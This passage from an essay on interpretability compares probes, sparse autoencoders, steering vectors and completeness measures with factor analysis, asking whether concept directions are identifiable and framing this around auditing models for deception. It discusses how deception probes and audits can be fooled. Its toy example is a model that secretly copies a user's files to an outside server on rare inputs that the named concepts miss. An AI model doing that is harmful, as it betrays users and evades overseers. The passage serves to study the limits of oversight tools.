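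These results are encouraging for probes, since moderate correlations did little harm. But the researchers knew all four concepts and could control how they varied. An auditor with a few hundred deceptive transcripts may not know whether they also tend to be longer, more formal or more obviously artificial. Each labelled concept was also spread over about ten SAE features rather than matching a single one.

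The direction depends on the layer, even with the same examples and the same rule. In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry (2026) computed differences of means for 17 concepts in 29 language models, and compared the directions at the first and last layers of the range around each concept's strongest separation. The average cosine between them was .285 (an angle of about 73 degrees), whereas it would have been about .97 if they had differed only by estimation error. The direction was more stable after that range, with an average cosine of .83 between its last layer and the next layer, where there was one.

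Henry estimated each layer's direction separately, so the result could equally reflect one representation changing direction as it passes through the network or early and late layers encoding different properties that distinguish the same sentences. Either way, an auditor cannot assume that a probe trained at one layer will work at another.

### Finding what one expects

Psychologists who already expected certain factors could rotate their axes towards them. In target rotation, the psychologist writes down the expected table of loadings, and a computer finds the axes whose loadings come closest to it. John Horn in 1967 and Lloyd Humphreys and colleagues in 1969 showed that rotation could also fit random targets, so a good match could mean little.

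Rotating factors can partly match even a random target, and the match is closer when there are fewer tests per factor. If a psychologist extracts m factors from p tests and lets the factors correlate, each rotated column of loadings can be any weighted sum of the original columns. Matching a target column is then a regression with m predictors and p data points, which accounts on average for m/p of the squared length of a random target. With 6 factors and 12 tests, this share is one half, so the congruence is about √.5 = .71. With 6 factors and 60 tests, the congruence is about .32.

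Probes have the same weakness, with dimensions in place of factors and examples in place of tests. If a researcher labels 2,000 examples by tossing a coin, a least-squares probe on 1,000 dimensions will account for about half the variance in the labels. With 4,096 dimensions and 1,000 examples, some direction will almost always separate heads from tails perfectly. Testing the probe on new examples exposes this, because it will predict their coin tosses no better than chance.

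A probe can succeed on new examples by memorising something they share with the old ones, such as individual words. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied probes that predicted parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. As a control, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and used it wherever the word occurred. A probe could predict these labels in new sentences only by memorising each word's label. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control.

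| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The network is slightly more accurate, but it could have reached that accuracy largely by memorising words. Accuracy and selectivity also rank ELMo's first two layers differently. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2 against 96.6 percent) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because each word's identity is easier to read from the first.

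*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the ideal probe for that task simply memorises each word's label. The objection is reasonable, and it means that selectivity does not measure how much grammar a layer contains. Researchers can still use selectivity to check whether a probe can memorise the answers.

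A control works best when it matches the shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether an internal state from a model's written reasoning would lead to success when patched into another run. Early states succeeded more often, so a probe could do well from position alone. One control therefore assigned a single random label to all the states at a position, and another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes beat the shuffled control, by an average of .284 AUROC in one model and .263 in the other, so they had detected more than position.

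### Explanations from random networks

A network is supposed to learn its concepts during training, so a method that finds the same concepts in an untrained network must be detecting something else. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares SAEs trained on language models of up to 6.9 billion parameters with SAEs trained on copies of those models with random weights. Another language model wrote an explanation of each feature, then used it to judge which words activated that feature. In many settings, and especially in the larger models, the explanations were about as accurate for the random networks as for the trained ones.

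The explanations of the random networks may have been correct, because a random network still gives different words different activations. An SAE can therefore find a feature for a particular word, and a person can name it correctly. In later layers, the trained models' features responded to a wider range of words, while the random models' features usually still responded to only one or a few. High scores therefore show that the names fit, but not that the network learned anything as abstract as deception.

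Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and restricted the sparse autoencoder (SAE). In different versions, they fixed its feature directions at random values, fixed the weights that determine when features become active, or let the directions turn by at most 37 degrees from a random start. These restricted SAEs scored .87 for interpretability, against .90 for fully trained ones, and .73 against .72 for causal editing. In thousands of dimensions, a 37-degree turn leaves considerable room to learn, but scores this close are still poor evidence that full training finds a model's own directions.

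*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "significant" brain activity because they had not corrected for the number of tests. The paper proposes comparing a trained network with many randomised copies of it. If k of B random copies do at least as well as the trained network, the p-value is

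p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

so 20 copies are enough for a p-value below .05 if none of them does as well. With 100 random copies of BERT, a widely used language model, probes for the sentiment of film reviews were no longer significantly better than chance would allow at any layer, although all of them easily beat guessing. Probes for parts of speech remained significant only in the middle layers.

BERT may still represent sentiment despite this result. Words such as "terrible" are strong clues to a review's sentiment, and they remain detectable after passing through random layers. The comparison measures what training added, and the trained model's advantage grew in later layers. In a third experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of another small model. The raw word vectors accounted for about 45 percent of the variation. Random layers reduced this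 to about 38 percent, and by the final layers the trained model was clearly ahead of its random copies.

An auditor could apply these controls to a deception probe with little extra work. If the transcripts come from 50 scenarios, the auditor can label each scenario at random and test whether the probe learns those labels too. If it does, it may have learned to recognise scenarios instead of deception, and the auditor should test it on scenarios left out of its training. Shuffling the real labels within each scenario would show whether the probe can distinguish honest from deceptive answers to the same prompt. Training a second probe on a randomised copy of the model would show how much of the first probe's success comes from the vocabulary. But a probe can pass all these tests and still track another concept that accompanies deception in every transcript.

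### What the label names

Researchers who learn features first and name them later have to ask whether each name fits its feature. Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026), in *Gated Concept Adapters*, warn that automatically generated names can sound plausible even when the evidence for them is weak. In their system, a language model proposes a name for each learned concept from phrases and examples that activate it, and a separate check compares the name with that evidence. They treat the names as summaries for people to inspect, not as the concepts' true meanings. They also note that emotion categories are finely divided and overlap, so a short remark may fit more than one.

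When people label the examples instead, they may disagree about what the word covers. Consistent disagreement about meaning is much more serious than occasional careless mistakes, which do little harm, because it can change the direction of the difference of means. If annotators mislabel 10 percent of each of two equally large classes at random, the difference of means shrinks by 20 percent but points the same way.

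Suppose a set of answers is split equally between honest answers, lies, and true statements chosen to mislead, with average activations of (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). One annotator labels only the lies as deceptive. The deceptive answers then average (1, 0) and the others average (0, .5), and subtracting the second average from the first gives the direction (1, −.5). A second annotator labels anything meant to mislead as deceptive, which gives the direction (.5, .5). The annotators agree on two-thirds of the answers, but their directions are 72 degrees apart. Along the first annotator's direction, misleading truths score −.5 and honest answers score 0, so an auditor who relied on these scores would rate the misleading answers as more honest.

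## Whether retraining and intervention single out the same directions

When two annotators' labels give directions 72 degrees apart, an auditor could look for evidence that does not depend on the labels. The auditor could retrain the model from a different random start and keep the directions that reappear, or change the activations along each candidate direction and keep the directions that change the model's behaviour as expected. If a network has its own units of representation, both tests should tend to select them.

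### New random starts

SAEs are well suited to the first test because they learn their features without labels. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the random seed, which determines the starting weights. An SAE's features have no natural order, so they used an algorithm that pairs each feature in one SAE with one in the other to maximize the average similarity. They ran the algorithm once on the encoder directions, which determine when a feature becomes active, and once on the decoder directions, which determine what it adds to the reconstruction. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

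Two SAEs with 32,768 features each, trained on one layer of the small language model Pythia-160M, shared 42 percent of their features, counting features as shared if their cosine was at least .7. With 131,072 features on a layer of Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 percent. The threshold was lenient compared with the one in psychology, where researchers compute their congruence coefficient with the same formula and want at least .85 before they call two factors even fairly similar. But .7 is far above chance, since the best match among 131,072 random directions in 4,096 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about .07.

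Adding more runs reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35 percent of the features in any one of them had no match in the other eight, and the trend suggested that this share would level off above zero. Many of the unmatched features were still interpretable. One SAE had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description was a good predictor of when the feature was active. The closest feature in a second SAE responded to characters inside longer words, often in foreign languages. An auditor who trained only the second SAE would not have found the citation feature.

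Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to the training objective, which has many local optima (solutions that no small change can improve). Work by Korznikov and colleagues suggests why so many of these optima are about equally good. They found that an SAE's loss stops falling early, while its decoder directions are still close to their random starting values, and that an SAE forced to keep its directions near those values scores almost as well as an unrestricted one. Two SAEs that start with different directions can therefore end with different directions, with little effect on the usual scores.

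More training data brings the features of different SAEs closer together, but much more slowly than it improves reconstruction. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 or 50 million activations with a reference trained on 500 million. The table gives its results on Gemma-2-2B for two kinds of SAE. A ReLU SAE penalises feature activity, and a BatchTopK SAE keeps only the largest feature values in each batch of text.

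| Training activations | BatchTopK: same partner by encoder and decoder | BatchTopK: both cosines also at least .7 | ReLU: both cosines also at least .7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% | 47.3% |

Having the same partner means little by itself. In one ReLU pair with moderate similarity, the smaller run's feature responded to medical topics, while its partner responded to mathematical expressions and code. Even the strict figures may be too high. In two of the three pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the feature has the same index number in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely unless both runs started from the same random values. Runs with independent starts would probably agree less.

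Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, as the dataset grows, an SAE trained on a fixed fraction of it converges on the same features as one trained on all of it. The proof assumes that training reaches the best solution and that every best solution contains the same features, though perhaps in a different order. The second assumption is the uniqueness an auditor would want to establish, so more data cannot guarantee it.

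### Larger dictionaries

The size of the dictionary also changes the features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete (with nothing missing) and atomic (with no unit that divides into smaller ones). To test completeness, they "stitched" SAEs of different sizes together, adding a feature from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measuring how the reconstruction error changed. If the error fell, the feature contained information that the smaller SAE lacked. If the error rose, the feature duplicated information already in the smaller SAE, so they used it to replace its counterparts there instead.

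They found both kinds of feature in GPT-2. A 1,536-feature SAE had a feature for the phrase "make sure", but no feature in a 768-feature SAE had a cosine similarity above about .3 with it. On text where that feature was active, the smaller SAE's error rose by .59, about twice as much as the larger one's. So smaller dictionaries miss some features, and enlarging them adds some of the missing ones.

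Other features in the larger SAEs recombined features the smaller ones already had. Suppose a network represents colour and shape along perpendicular directions, and an SAE reconstructs the network's activation for a blue square. With one feature for "blue" and one for "square", each of length 1, the SAE uses an amount of 1 of each, so a penalty equal to the sum of the amounts is 2. A larger dictionary has room for a single "blue square" feature, also of length 1, halfway between the two. An amount of √2 ≈ 1.41 of this feature gives exactly the same reconstruction with a lower penalty. The penalty therefore favours merging two independent properties, even though the network in this example represents them separately.

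Leask and colleagues tested whether features are atomic by training a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. A language model that saw only the descriptions of a feature's parts picked the right feature from five options 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. The parts also resembled the features of an ordinary SAE of about the same size as the meta-SAE.

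A meta-SAE analyses features roughly as second-order factor analysis analyses correlated factors, and it raises the same question of which level is real. The decomposition explained only 55 percent of the variance in the feature directions, so the "Einstein" feature may include something that its components don't capture. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist. They advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and choose the one that suits the task.

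### Stable features and shared subspaces

An average over a whole dictionary could hide a set of features that almost every run finds. To look for such a set, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*) trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2. Each SAE had 16,384 features, of which 64 could be active at a time. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least .7 to that feature's. On average, a feature had a match in about 75 percent of them.

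Individual features varied widely around the average. About half were stable, reappearing in at least 95 percent of the runs, while 8 to 10 percent were unstable, reappearing in 5 percent or fewer. Stable features more often concerned phrases and how words work in a sentence, such as "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. Unstable ones tended to concern spelling, such as "wr" at the start of a word. GPT-5 could tell the two groups apart with 88 percent accuracy from the written descriptions alone.

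This result is much more encouraging than Paulo and Belrose's 30 percent, and several differences between the studies could explain the gap. Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions, and they used a smaller model, a different part of the network and a dictionary one-eighth the size. Requiring one-to-one pairs, as Paulo and Belrose did, hardly changed which features matched. The effect of dictionary size varies and can be large. On one layer of Pythia-160M, doubling the dictionary from 32,768 to 65,536 features raised the share of unstable features from 10 to 47 percent, but on GPT-2 the same change lowered it slightly.

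Gerasimov and colleagues then compared the two groups by switching off either a random set of stable features or a random set of unstable ones four times as large. Unstable features are active on 0.18 percent of tokens on average and stable ones on 0.44 percent, so the unstable set accounted for about 1.6 times as many activations. Even so, removing it damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-word predictions much less than removing the stable set did. The features that come back in nearly every run therefore also matter most to the model's output, at least as a group.

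The unstable features were concentrated in a part of the activation space that was similar from run to run, so they were not simply noise. A classifier trained to recognise unstable directions in one SAE did about as well on another. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that each run finds roughly the same subspace but different axes within it, much as two psychologists might rotate the same two factors differently.

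They showed that this can happen with artificial data whose true features they knew. The data had 32 dimensions and 100 features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The SAEs found the other 80 features in almost every run. They also recovered the plane better than chance, but the directions inside it reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

The evidence for a shared subspace is weaker in GPT-2 than in the artificial data because the subspace is so large. When dimensions are weighted by how much variation they carry, the unstable features occupy about 450 to 500 of the layer's 768 dimensions. A random subspace of that size would contain about 60 percent of a typical vector's squared length, so two runs would overlap a good deal by chance. Gerasimov and colleagues compare the overlap with a random subspace only for the artificial data. The classifier's success across runs is better evidence,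 because the classifier had to separate unstable directions from all the others.

These results support an answer between the realist's and the pragmatist's. For about half of the features in this SAE, the activations and the training method together determine a direction fairly well. For the unstable features, they determine at most a region, and a 450-dimensional region is much too large for one label. More training does not seem to eliminate the unstable features, whose share was still about 8 percent after 10 billion tokens.

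### What replication leaves open

Retraining can recover the same direction every time even if that direction isn't a unit of the network. Principal component analysis has no random start, so it returns the same axes whenever we run it on the same activations, but this isn't evidence that the components are concepts. Likewise, if a sparsity penalty rewards an SAE for merging "blue" and "square", the SAE may merge them from every random start.

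Researchers can also raise the replication rate by choosing a different activation function. In Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison, 81 percent of the features in a ReLU SAE were stable and only 0.3 percent were unstable, but the SAE explained 83 percent of the variance in the activations, compared with 89 percent for the standard version. Paulo and Belrose also found ReLU SAEs more stable. Using ReLU leaves fewer equally good solutions, but this doesn't make the remaining ones more accurate.

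The matching threshold also allows some disagreement between features. If two features each have a cosine of .7 with a third, their cosine with each other could be as low as 2 × .49 − 1 = −.02, which is slightly more than a right angle. So 95 successful matches do not guarantee that the 95 features point in similar directions.

Failure to replicate is not good evidence against a feature either. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some very rare, and trained four kinds of SAE on them. All four explained about 71 percent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features, nearly all of them among the most common. Two such SAEs could agree on the common features but miss the same rare ones or represent them differently, even though the rare features are real.

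Replication is still useful as a check on labels. Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. Automatic descriptions of the features could still score highly, as Heap and colleagues had found with other models, but almost none of the features were stable. A high replication rate therefore shows that the SAE has found something the network learned in training, which an accurate description alone does not show.

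However, all 96 SAEs used activations from the same trained copy of GPT-2. Researchers would have to retrain GPT-2 as well to find out whether a concept has a direction in GPT-2 generally. The coordinates of the residual stream would differ between the two models, so researchers could not compare directions by cosine without first fitting a transformation between the models. Alternatively, they could compare the texts on which features are active.

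*PhysSAE* (2026) retrained both the SAEs and the underlying networks, which were small and learned to solve differential equations from physics. Three SAEs trained on the same network had quite different features, with an average cosine of about .35 between matched pairs. When the networks were retrained, a measure of how narrowly the causal effects were localised stayed about the same. The effects can apparently be similarly concentrated in two runs even when the directions that carry them differ.

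### The null-space argument

Intervention seems to offer a way out, because a direction that changes the model's behaviour cannot be just a summary of the activations. But many directions may change it in the same way. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, show this with a short argument. A language model gives every possible next word a score, called a logit. If we add a small steering vector v to the activations, the logits change by approximately Jv, where J is a table of how strongly each logit responds to each coordinate. Now suppose that some other vector v₀ has no effect, so that Jv₀ = 0. Then

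J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

and v + v₀ steers the model exactly as v does. The set of all such v₀ is the null space of J. If it contains anything besides zero, infinitely many steering vectors have the same effect.

Suppose a layer has three numbers and the model has two outputs. The first output is the sum of the first and third numbers, and the second output is the sum of the second and third. Adding the vector (1, 1, −1) to the layer then changes neither output, because its contributions to each output cancel. Adding any of the three vectors below raises the first output by 1 and leaves the second unchanged.

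| Steering vector | Change in outputs | Angle to the first vector |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) | 0° |
| (0, −1, 1) | (1, 0) | 90° |
| (−1, −2, 2) | (1, 0) | 109° |

A researcher who found any one of these vectors could correctly report that it controls the first output, but would be wrong to add that the concept lies along it.

The argument is correct as algebra, but two of its conditions may not hold in a real model. It assumes small changes, but steering vectors are often large. It also requires directions with exactly no effect, but a language model has many more logits than activations per token, so J may have no null space, only directions with weak effects. Venkatesh and Kurapath reply that J's effective rank, the number of directions with a substantial effect, is usually much smaller than the number of dimensions. Different vectors would then have nearly the same effect, which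 is a weaker result but would be almost as much of a problem for an auditor.

Venkatesh and Kurapath, however, measured how many dimensions the activations vary along, rather than measuring J. They found about 60 of 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and about 130 of 2,048 in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. If they took one activation vector from each of their 200 prompts, as their definitions suggest, the count could not have exceeded 199 in any model. Also, pushing activations along a direction in which they seldom vary may still have a strong effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they have not shown the two kinds of inactive direction to be the same.

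### Tests on two models and five traits

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested the idea with steering vectors for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. They computed each vector as a difference of means over 50 pairs of prompts, added it to the middle layer of each model, and scored the generated text with a classifier. They then added a random perpendicular vector of length 1 to each steering vector and repeated the test.

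They report the change in scores as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and treat anything below .2 as negligible. Across ten random vectors for each trait, d averaged .12 for Llama and .13 for Qwen. With 100 test prompts, differences of about this size would appear even if the random vectors had no effect on the scores.

This shows that steering is robust to a random addition, which is a much weaker claim than equivalence. The altered vector still contains all of the original one. Suppose formality depended on a single direction g, so that the effect of any vector v was gᵀv. In 4,096 dimensions, a random vector of length 1 has a cosine of about 1/64 with g, so adding it would hardly change the formality of the text. We would therefore expect the same result even if formality had exactly one direction.

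The same formula shows how the concept could have a unique direction even though its steering vectors are not unique. Every v with the same value of gᵀv has the same effect on formality. For example, up to 100 mutually orthogonal vectors could each have a cosine of 0.1 with g, and each would work as well as g if it were ten times as long as g. To first order, there is still only one g for a given prompt and measure of formality.

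Venkatesh and Kurapath also compared the logits directly, this time using perpendicular and random vectors of the same length as v. The table gives the distance between the model's logits under different conditions.

| Model and trait | Unsteered vs. v | v vs. v plus a perpendicular vector | v vs. a random vector alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, formality | 43.7 | 40.9 | 57.8 |
| Qwen, truthfulness | 113.1 | 118.2 | 165.9 |
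| Llama, formality | 119.1 | 64.4 | 136.6 |
| Llama, truthfulness | 206.0 | 121.3 | 226.7 |

They emphasise that the third column is smaller than the fourth, but it would be smaller even if every direction affected the logits equally. Adding a perpendicular vector of the same length to v gives a vector one length away from v, whereas an unrelated vector of that length is √2 ≈ 1.41 lengths away. Qwen's figures are close to that ratio, and the perpendicular vector changed its logits about as much as steering did. In Llama, the perpendicular vector had a smaller effect, but still far from zero. These vectors therefore changed the output considerably in ways that the formality and truthfulness classifiers did not measure, so they were not in the null space.

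A second experiment compared vectors from two different methods, a comparison that could in principle show real equivalence. One vector was the difference of means, and the other was the first principal component of the activations for the same prompts. The cosines between them ranged from −.54 to .32, yet the resulting texts never differed by more than about a quarter of a standard deviation. For sentiment in Llama, the texts differed by only d = .19 even though the two vectors pointed in substantially opposite directions.

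The two near-opposite vectors would also have similar scores if neither made the text more positive than the unsteered model's, so we need the unsteered scores to know whether either vector works. Venkatesh and Kurapath do not give those scores for this comparison. They included a steering strength of zero in a separate test, but that test compared v with v plus a perpendicular vector. The negative cosine is also less striking than it looks, because the sign of a principal component is arbitrary, and reversing it would turn −.54 into .54.

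Their other results are mixed. When they tried 50 random directions for each trait, the average d for sentiment was .27 in Llama and .29 in Qwen, both above their own threshold. In a test on different kinds of prompt, d reached about .7 for truthfulness and agreeableness, which they attributed to noisy classifiers. The experiments thus add little to the algebra, which is enough to support their main warning that a vector can change one behaviour without this showing that it represents the concept.

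### Side effects

An intervention can also change concepts other than its target. Mueller and colleagues found that most SAE features correlated with only one of the four concepts in their generated sentences, so they expected each feature to steer only that concept. For each concept, they took the feature that correlated with it best, set it to five times the highest value it reached in training, and used probes on the model's last layer to measure the change in all four concepts.

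They define a feature's selectivity as the size of its effect on its own concept divided by the total size of its effects on values of the other concepts. With only weak correlations in the training sentences, average selectivity in Gemma-2-2B was .25 with ReLU SAEs and .45 with TopK SAEs. A score of .25 means the side effects together were four times as large as the intended effect. They were spread over seven to nine other values, such as "past tense" or "fantasy", so a typical side effect was about half the size of the intended one. The best TopK features in the smaller Pythia-70M scored about 1, so a typical side effect there was about an eighth the size of the intended one.

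One possible reason is that the features that respond to a concept in the input are mostly not the ones that control it in the output, and Mueller and colleagues cite evidence for this. Their interventions also set features to five times their usual maximum, which the model never does itself, and gentler steering might be more selective. The probes measured the last layer's activations rather than the text itself. Even so, the experiment shows that a feature's correlation with only one concept does not predict that changing the feature will affect only that concept.

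When Mueller and colleagues steered two features at once, the result was almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, with an R² between .98 and 1. For example, if feature A raises positive sentiment by 2 and past tense by 1, and feature B raises them by 0.5 and 3, steering both would raise sentiment by about 2.5 and past tense by about 4. Features can therefore act independently and still each affect several concepts.

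If effects add up like this, we can also cancel them. Steering A by one unit and B by minus one-third raises sentiment by 1.83 and leaves tense unchanged. The combined vector is useful for control, but it is selective only for the concepts we measured. Someone who also measured formality might find that the vector changes formality too, and would choose a different mixture. Selectivity depends on the list of concepts, much as simple structure depends on the battery of tests.

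### Stronger interventions

Unlike a probe, a steering experiment can show that a direction has a causal effect on behaviour. If adding a vector v changes a behaviour compared with the unmodified model, and adding a random vector of the same length does not, then the later layers respond to v in a way that affects that behaviour. This does not show that the model normally uses v, that v is the only vector with this effect, or that the effect is limited to the named concept.

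Measuring more outputs narrows the choice of vectors. In the example with three numbers, suppose we also record a third output that responds only to the third number. The vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, −1, 1) and (−1, −2, 2) now change the outputs by (1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 2), so we can tell them apart. Every nonzero vector now changes at least one output. The steering vectors for evaluation awareness that Nanda and colleagues discussed also looked alike until researchers measured a second behaviour.

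Using different prompts may help for the same reason. Each prompt has its own J, so a vector goes undetected only if it has no effect under any of them. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that adding prompts would not help because all prompts test the same few dimensions, but they assume this rather than measure it.

Researchers can also examine the layers between the intervention and the output. Two vectors added at layer 16 might produce the same logits but different activations at layer 20. If v represents formality at layer 16, the change it causes at layer 17 should resemble the formality vector computed from the same examples at that layer. A vector that affects formality in some other way might fail this test.

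Side effects are most informative when researchers predict them, as Thurstone did when he constructed new tests and predicted their loadings. Someone who claims to have a formality vector could predict that adding it will reduce contractions in replies on any subject, that subtracting it will increase them, and that neither will change the answers to arithmetic problems. A vector for "business correspondence" might meet the first two predictions when the subject is work but fail them when it is football. The best strengths to use are those the model reaches by itself, because an effect at five times the natural maximum may be little evidence about normal operation.

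The directions that retraining and intervention single out only partly overlap. Gerasimov and colleagues' stable features had larger effects than their unstable ones, as a realist would expect. But Ghosh and colleagues found that interventions can work about equally well with features that do not replicate. In one test, they removed the features associated with one class of text and checked whether the effect was confined to that class. BatchTopK SAEs trained on 5 million activations did about as well as the reference trained on 500 million, although only 2.2 percent of their features strictly matched. Many different sets of directions apparently worked for that purpose. A more demanding experiment would take one stable feature, steer with the version of it from each of the 96 SAEs, and compare all the side effects. If these differed, the versions would share a label and an approximate direction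 but not the same effects.

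## What named concepts leave out of a trained network

Even a direction that reliably reappears after retraining accounts for only part of what a network computes, and a list of named directions may omit something important. Psychologists have the same problem with ε, the factor-model term that combines measurement error with whatever is specific to one test.

In the four-test example, the two factors account for .68 of the variance in vocabulary scores and leave .32 to ε. Suppose .20 of this comes from knowing Latin, which helps pupils guess rare words but doesn't help with the other three tests, and the remaining .12 comes from luck and lapses of attention. The psychologist can't separate these two parts using the correlations among the four tests. If the pupils took a second vocabulary test of the same kind, the two vocabulary tests would correlate at .68 + .20 = .88, and the psychologist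 would learn that most of ε was systematic. Preacher and MacCallum had this difficulty with the metal boxes, where cost had only one direct measure.

Subtracting the part of a network's activations that a list of named concepts accounts for leaves a similar remainder. Unlike a psychologist, who cannot observe ε, researchers can compute this remainder exactly, but they still have to find out whether anything in it matters.

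### Small variance, large effect

Suppose the named concepts in a layer have a total variance of 1, and one other coordinate is unnamed. That coordinate is 1 on one input in a thousand and 0 on the rest, so its variance is .001 × .999, or about .001. The named concepts then explain 1/1.001, or about 99.9 percent, of the variance.

Now suppose the model copies a user's files to an outside server exactly when the unnamed coordinate is 1. If that coordinate is independent of the named concepts, an auditor can't use them to predict when this will happen, even though they explain 99.9 percent of the variance. If the coordinate took the value 0.1 instead of 1, and the next layer multiplied it by a weight ten times as large, the model would behave identically, but the coordinate's share of the variance would fall from 0.1 percent to 0.001 percent.

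Real networks also give some features much more variance than others. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) studied networks trained to compute several features of their input. Lampinen (2025) summarises the result in *Representation biases*, saying that networks may represent simple features more strongly and consistently than complex ones. SAEs learn by minimising squared error, so they favour features with high variance and may miss others that matter to the computation. This bias is a particular concern for auditors because deception is probably among the more complex things a model could represent.

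### Misplaced credit

An omitted concept can also distort what researchers conclude about the named ones. Suppose a model's tendency to refuse a request is

y = c + r

where c is a named concept, "the request is harmful", and r is an unnamed one, "the request is unusual". Both have variance 1, and they correlate at .6 because harmful requests tend to be unusual. A researcher who knows only about c and regresses y on it will find a coefficient of

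cov(c, y) / var(c) = 1 + .6 = 1.6

The true effect of c is 1, and the other .6 comes from r. The researcher would see no sign of this in the fit, since c alone explains 1.6²/3.2 = 80 percent of the variance in y. If the correlation were −.6 instead, the coefficient would be .4 and c would explain only 20 percent, even though its own effect would still be 1.

Intervening on c reveals the mistake only if r stays the same. A steering vector computed as a difference of means usually includes whatever is correlated with the label, so a vector that raises c by 1 might also raise r by 0.6. Refusal would then rise by 1.6, and the experiment would appear to confirm the regression. The error would show up later if people learned to phrase harmful requests in ordinary ways, because c and r would no longer be correlated and the model would refuse less often than the researcher predicted.

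### Measures of completeness

Several named concepts may each be mildly related to a prediction while the one that matters most is missing, as *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) points out. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, had proposed a way to measure how much a list leaves out. They score each input on the listed concepts, train a small network to turn those scores back into activations, and feed the result to the remaining layers of the original model. The completeness score is

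(accuracy from concepts − accuracy of guessing) / (accuracy of the model − accuracy of guessing)

They applied it to a network that classified film reviews as positive or negative with 90 percent accuracy. Four concepts, two mostly negative and two mostly positive, had a completeness of .97. If guessing is right half the time, the concepts alone gave an accuracy of about 89 percent. But the score covers only the distinction between positive and negative reviews. The same four concepts might be useless for working out a film's genre, even if the activations contained that information.

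The score also depends on which inputs researchers test. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) gives a formula for the best accuracy possible from one yes-or-no concept c when the model's output h is either +1 or −1:

½ + ½ Σₗ |E[h | c = l]| · P(c = l)

Here E[h | c = l] is the average output when the concept has the value l. If the model copies files (+1) on one input in a thousand, its average output is −.998. An unrelated concept, such as a coin toss, doesn't change this average, so the formula gives ½ + ½ × .998 = .999. The score is high because predicting that the model will never copy files is right 99.9 percent of the time.

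The completeness score then depends on which kind of guessing we use as the baseline. If the baseline is tossing a coin, the score is (.999 − .5)/(1 − .5) = .998. If the baseline is always giving the more common answer, the score is 0. A test set with equal numbers of both cases would also give 0, but the auditor would already have to know about the behaviour to assemble one.

A low completeness score is also hard to interpret. Yeh and colleagues give the example of a model that answers yes when an odd number of m independent concepts are present. Someone who knows all but one of the concepts can do no better than guess, so completeness is 0 until the last concept is added, when it rises to 1. A researcher adding concepts one at a time would see no progress until the list was complete.

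Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, measure completeness against the model's own outputs instead of the correct labels, so a model's mistakes need explaining as well. They also allow any function from concept scores to outputs. They prove that

incompleteness ≤ output error ≤ L × reconstruction error

where the output error comes from replacing the activations with their reconstruction, and L is the most by which the later layers can magnify a change. In an image classifier, the output error was only about a quarter or a tenth of the upper bound, depending on the layer. One reason was that most of the reconstruction error lay in directions to which the later layers were insensitive.

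In the file-copying example, all of the error lies in a direction to which the output is very sensitive. Suppose the unnamed coordinate changes the output by 10 when it is 1. If we leave it out, the root-mean-square error is √.001 = .032 in the activations and .32 in the output. The .32 averages an error of 0 on 999 inputs and 10 on the remaining one.

Perfect completeness is also easy to achieve without any concepts, because the raw activations, or any rotation of them, reproduce the model's output exactly. Completeness therefore can't be used to choose between sets of axes, and Kůr and colleagues accept that researchers have to evaluate the meaning of concepts separately.

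### What sparse autoencoders miss

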